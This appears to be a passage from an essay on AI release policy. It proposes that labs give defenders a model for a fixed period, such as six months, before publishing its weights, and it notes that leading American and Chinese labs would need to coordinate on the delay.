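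Another compromise is to give defenders the model for a fixed period before publishing its weights. Labs could agree on six months, for example, and adjust the period according to how many reported flaws maintainers had fixed. But the first lab to publish early would gain users and end the delay for everyone, so at least the leading American and Chinese labs would need to take part.
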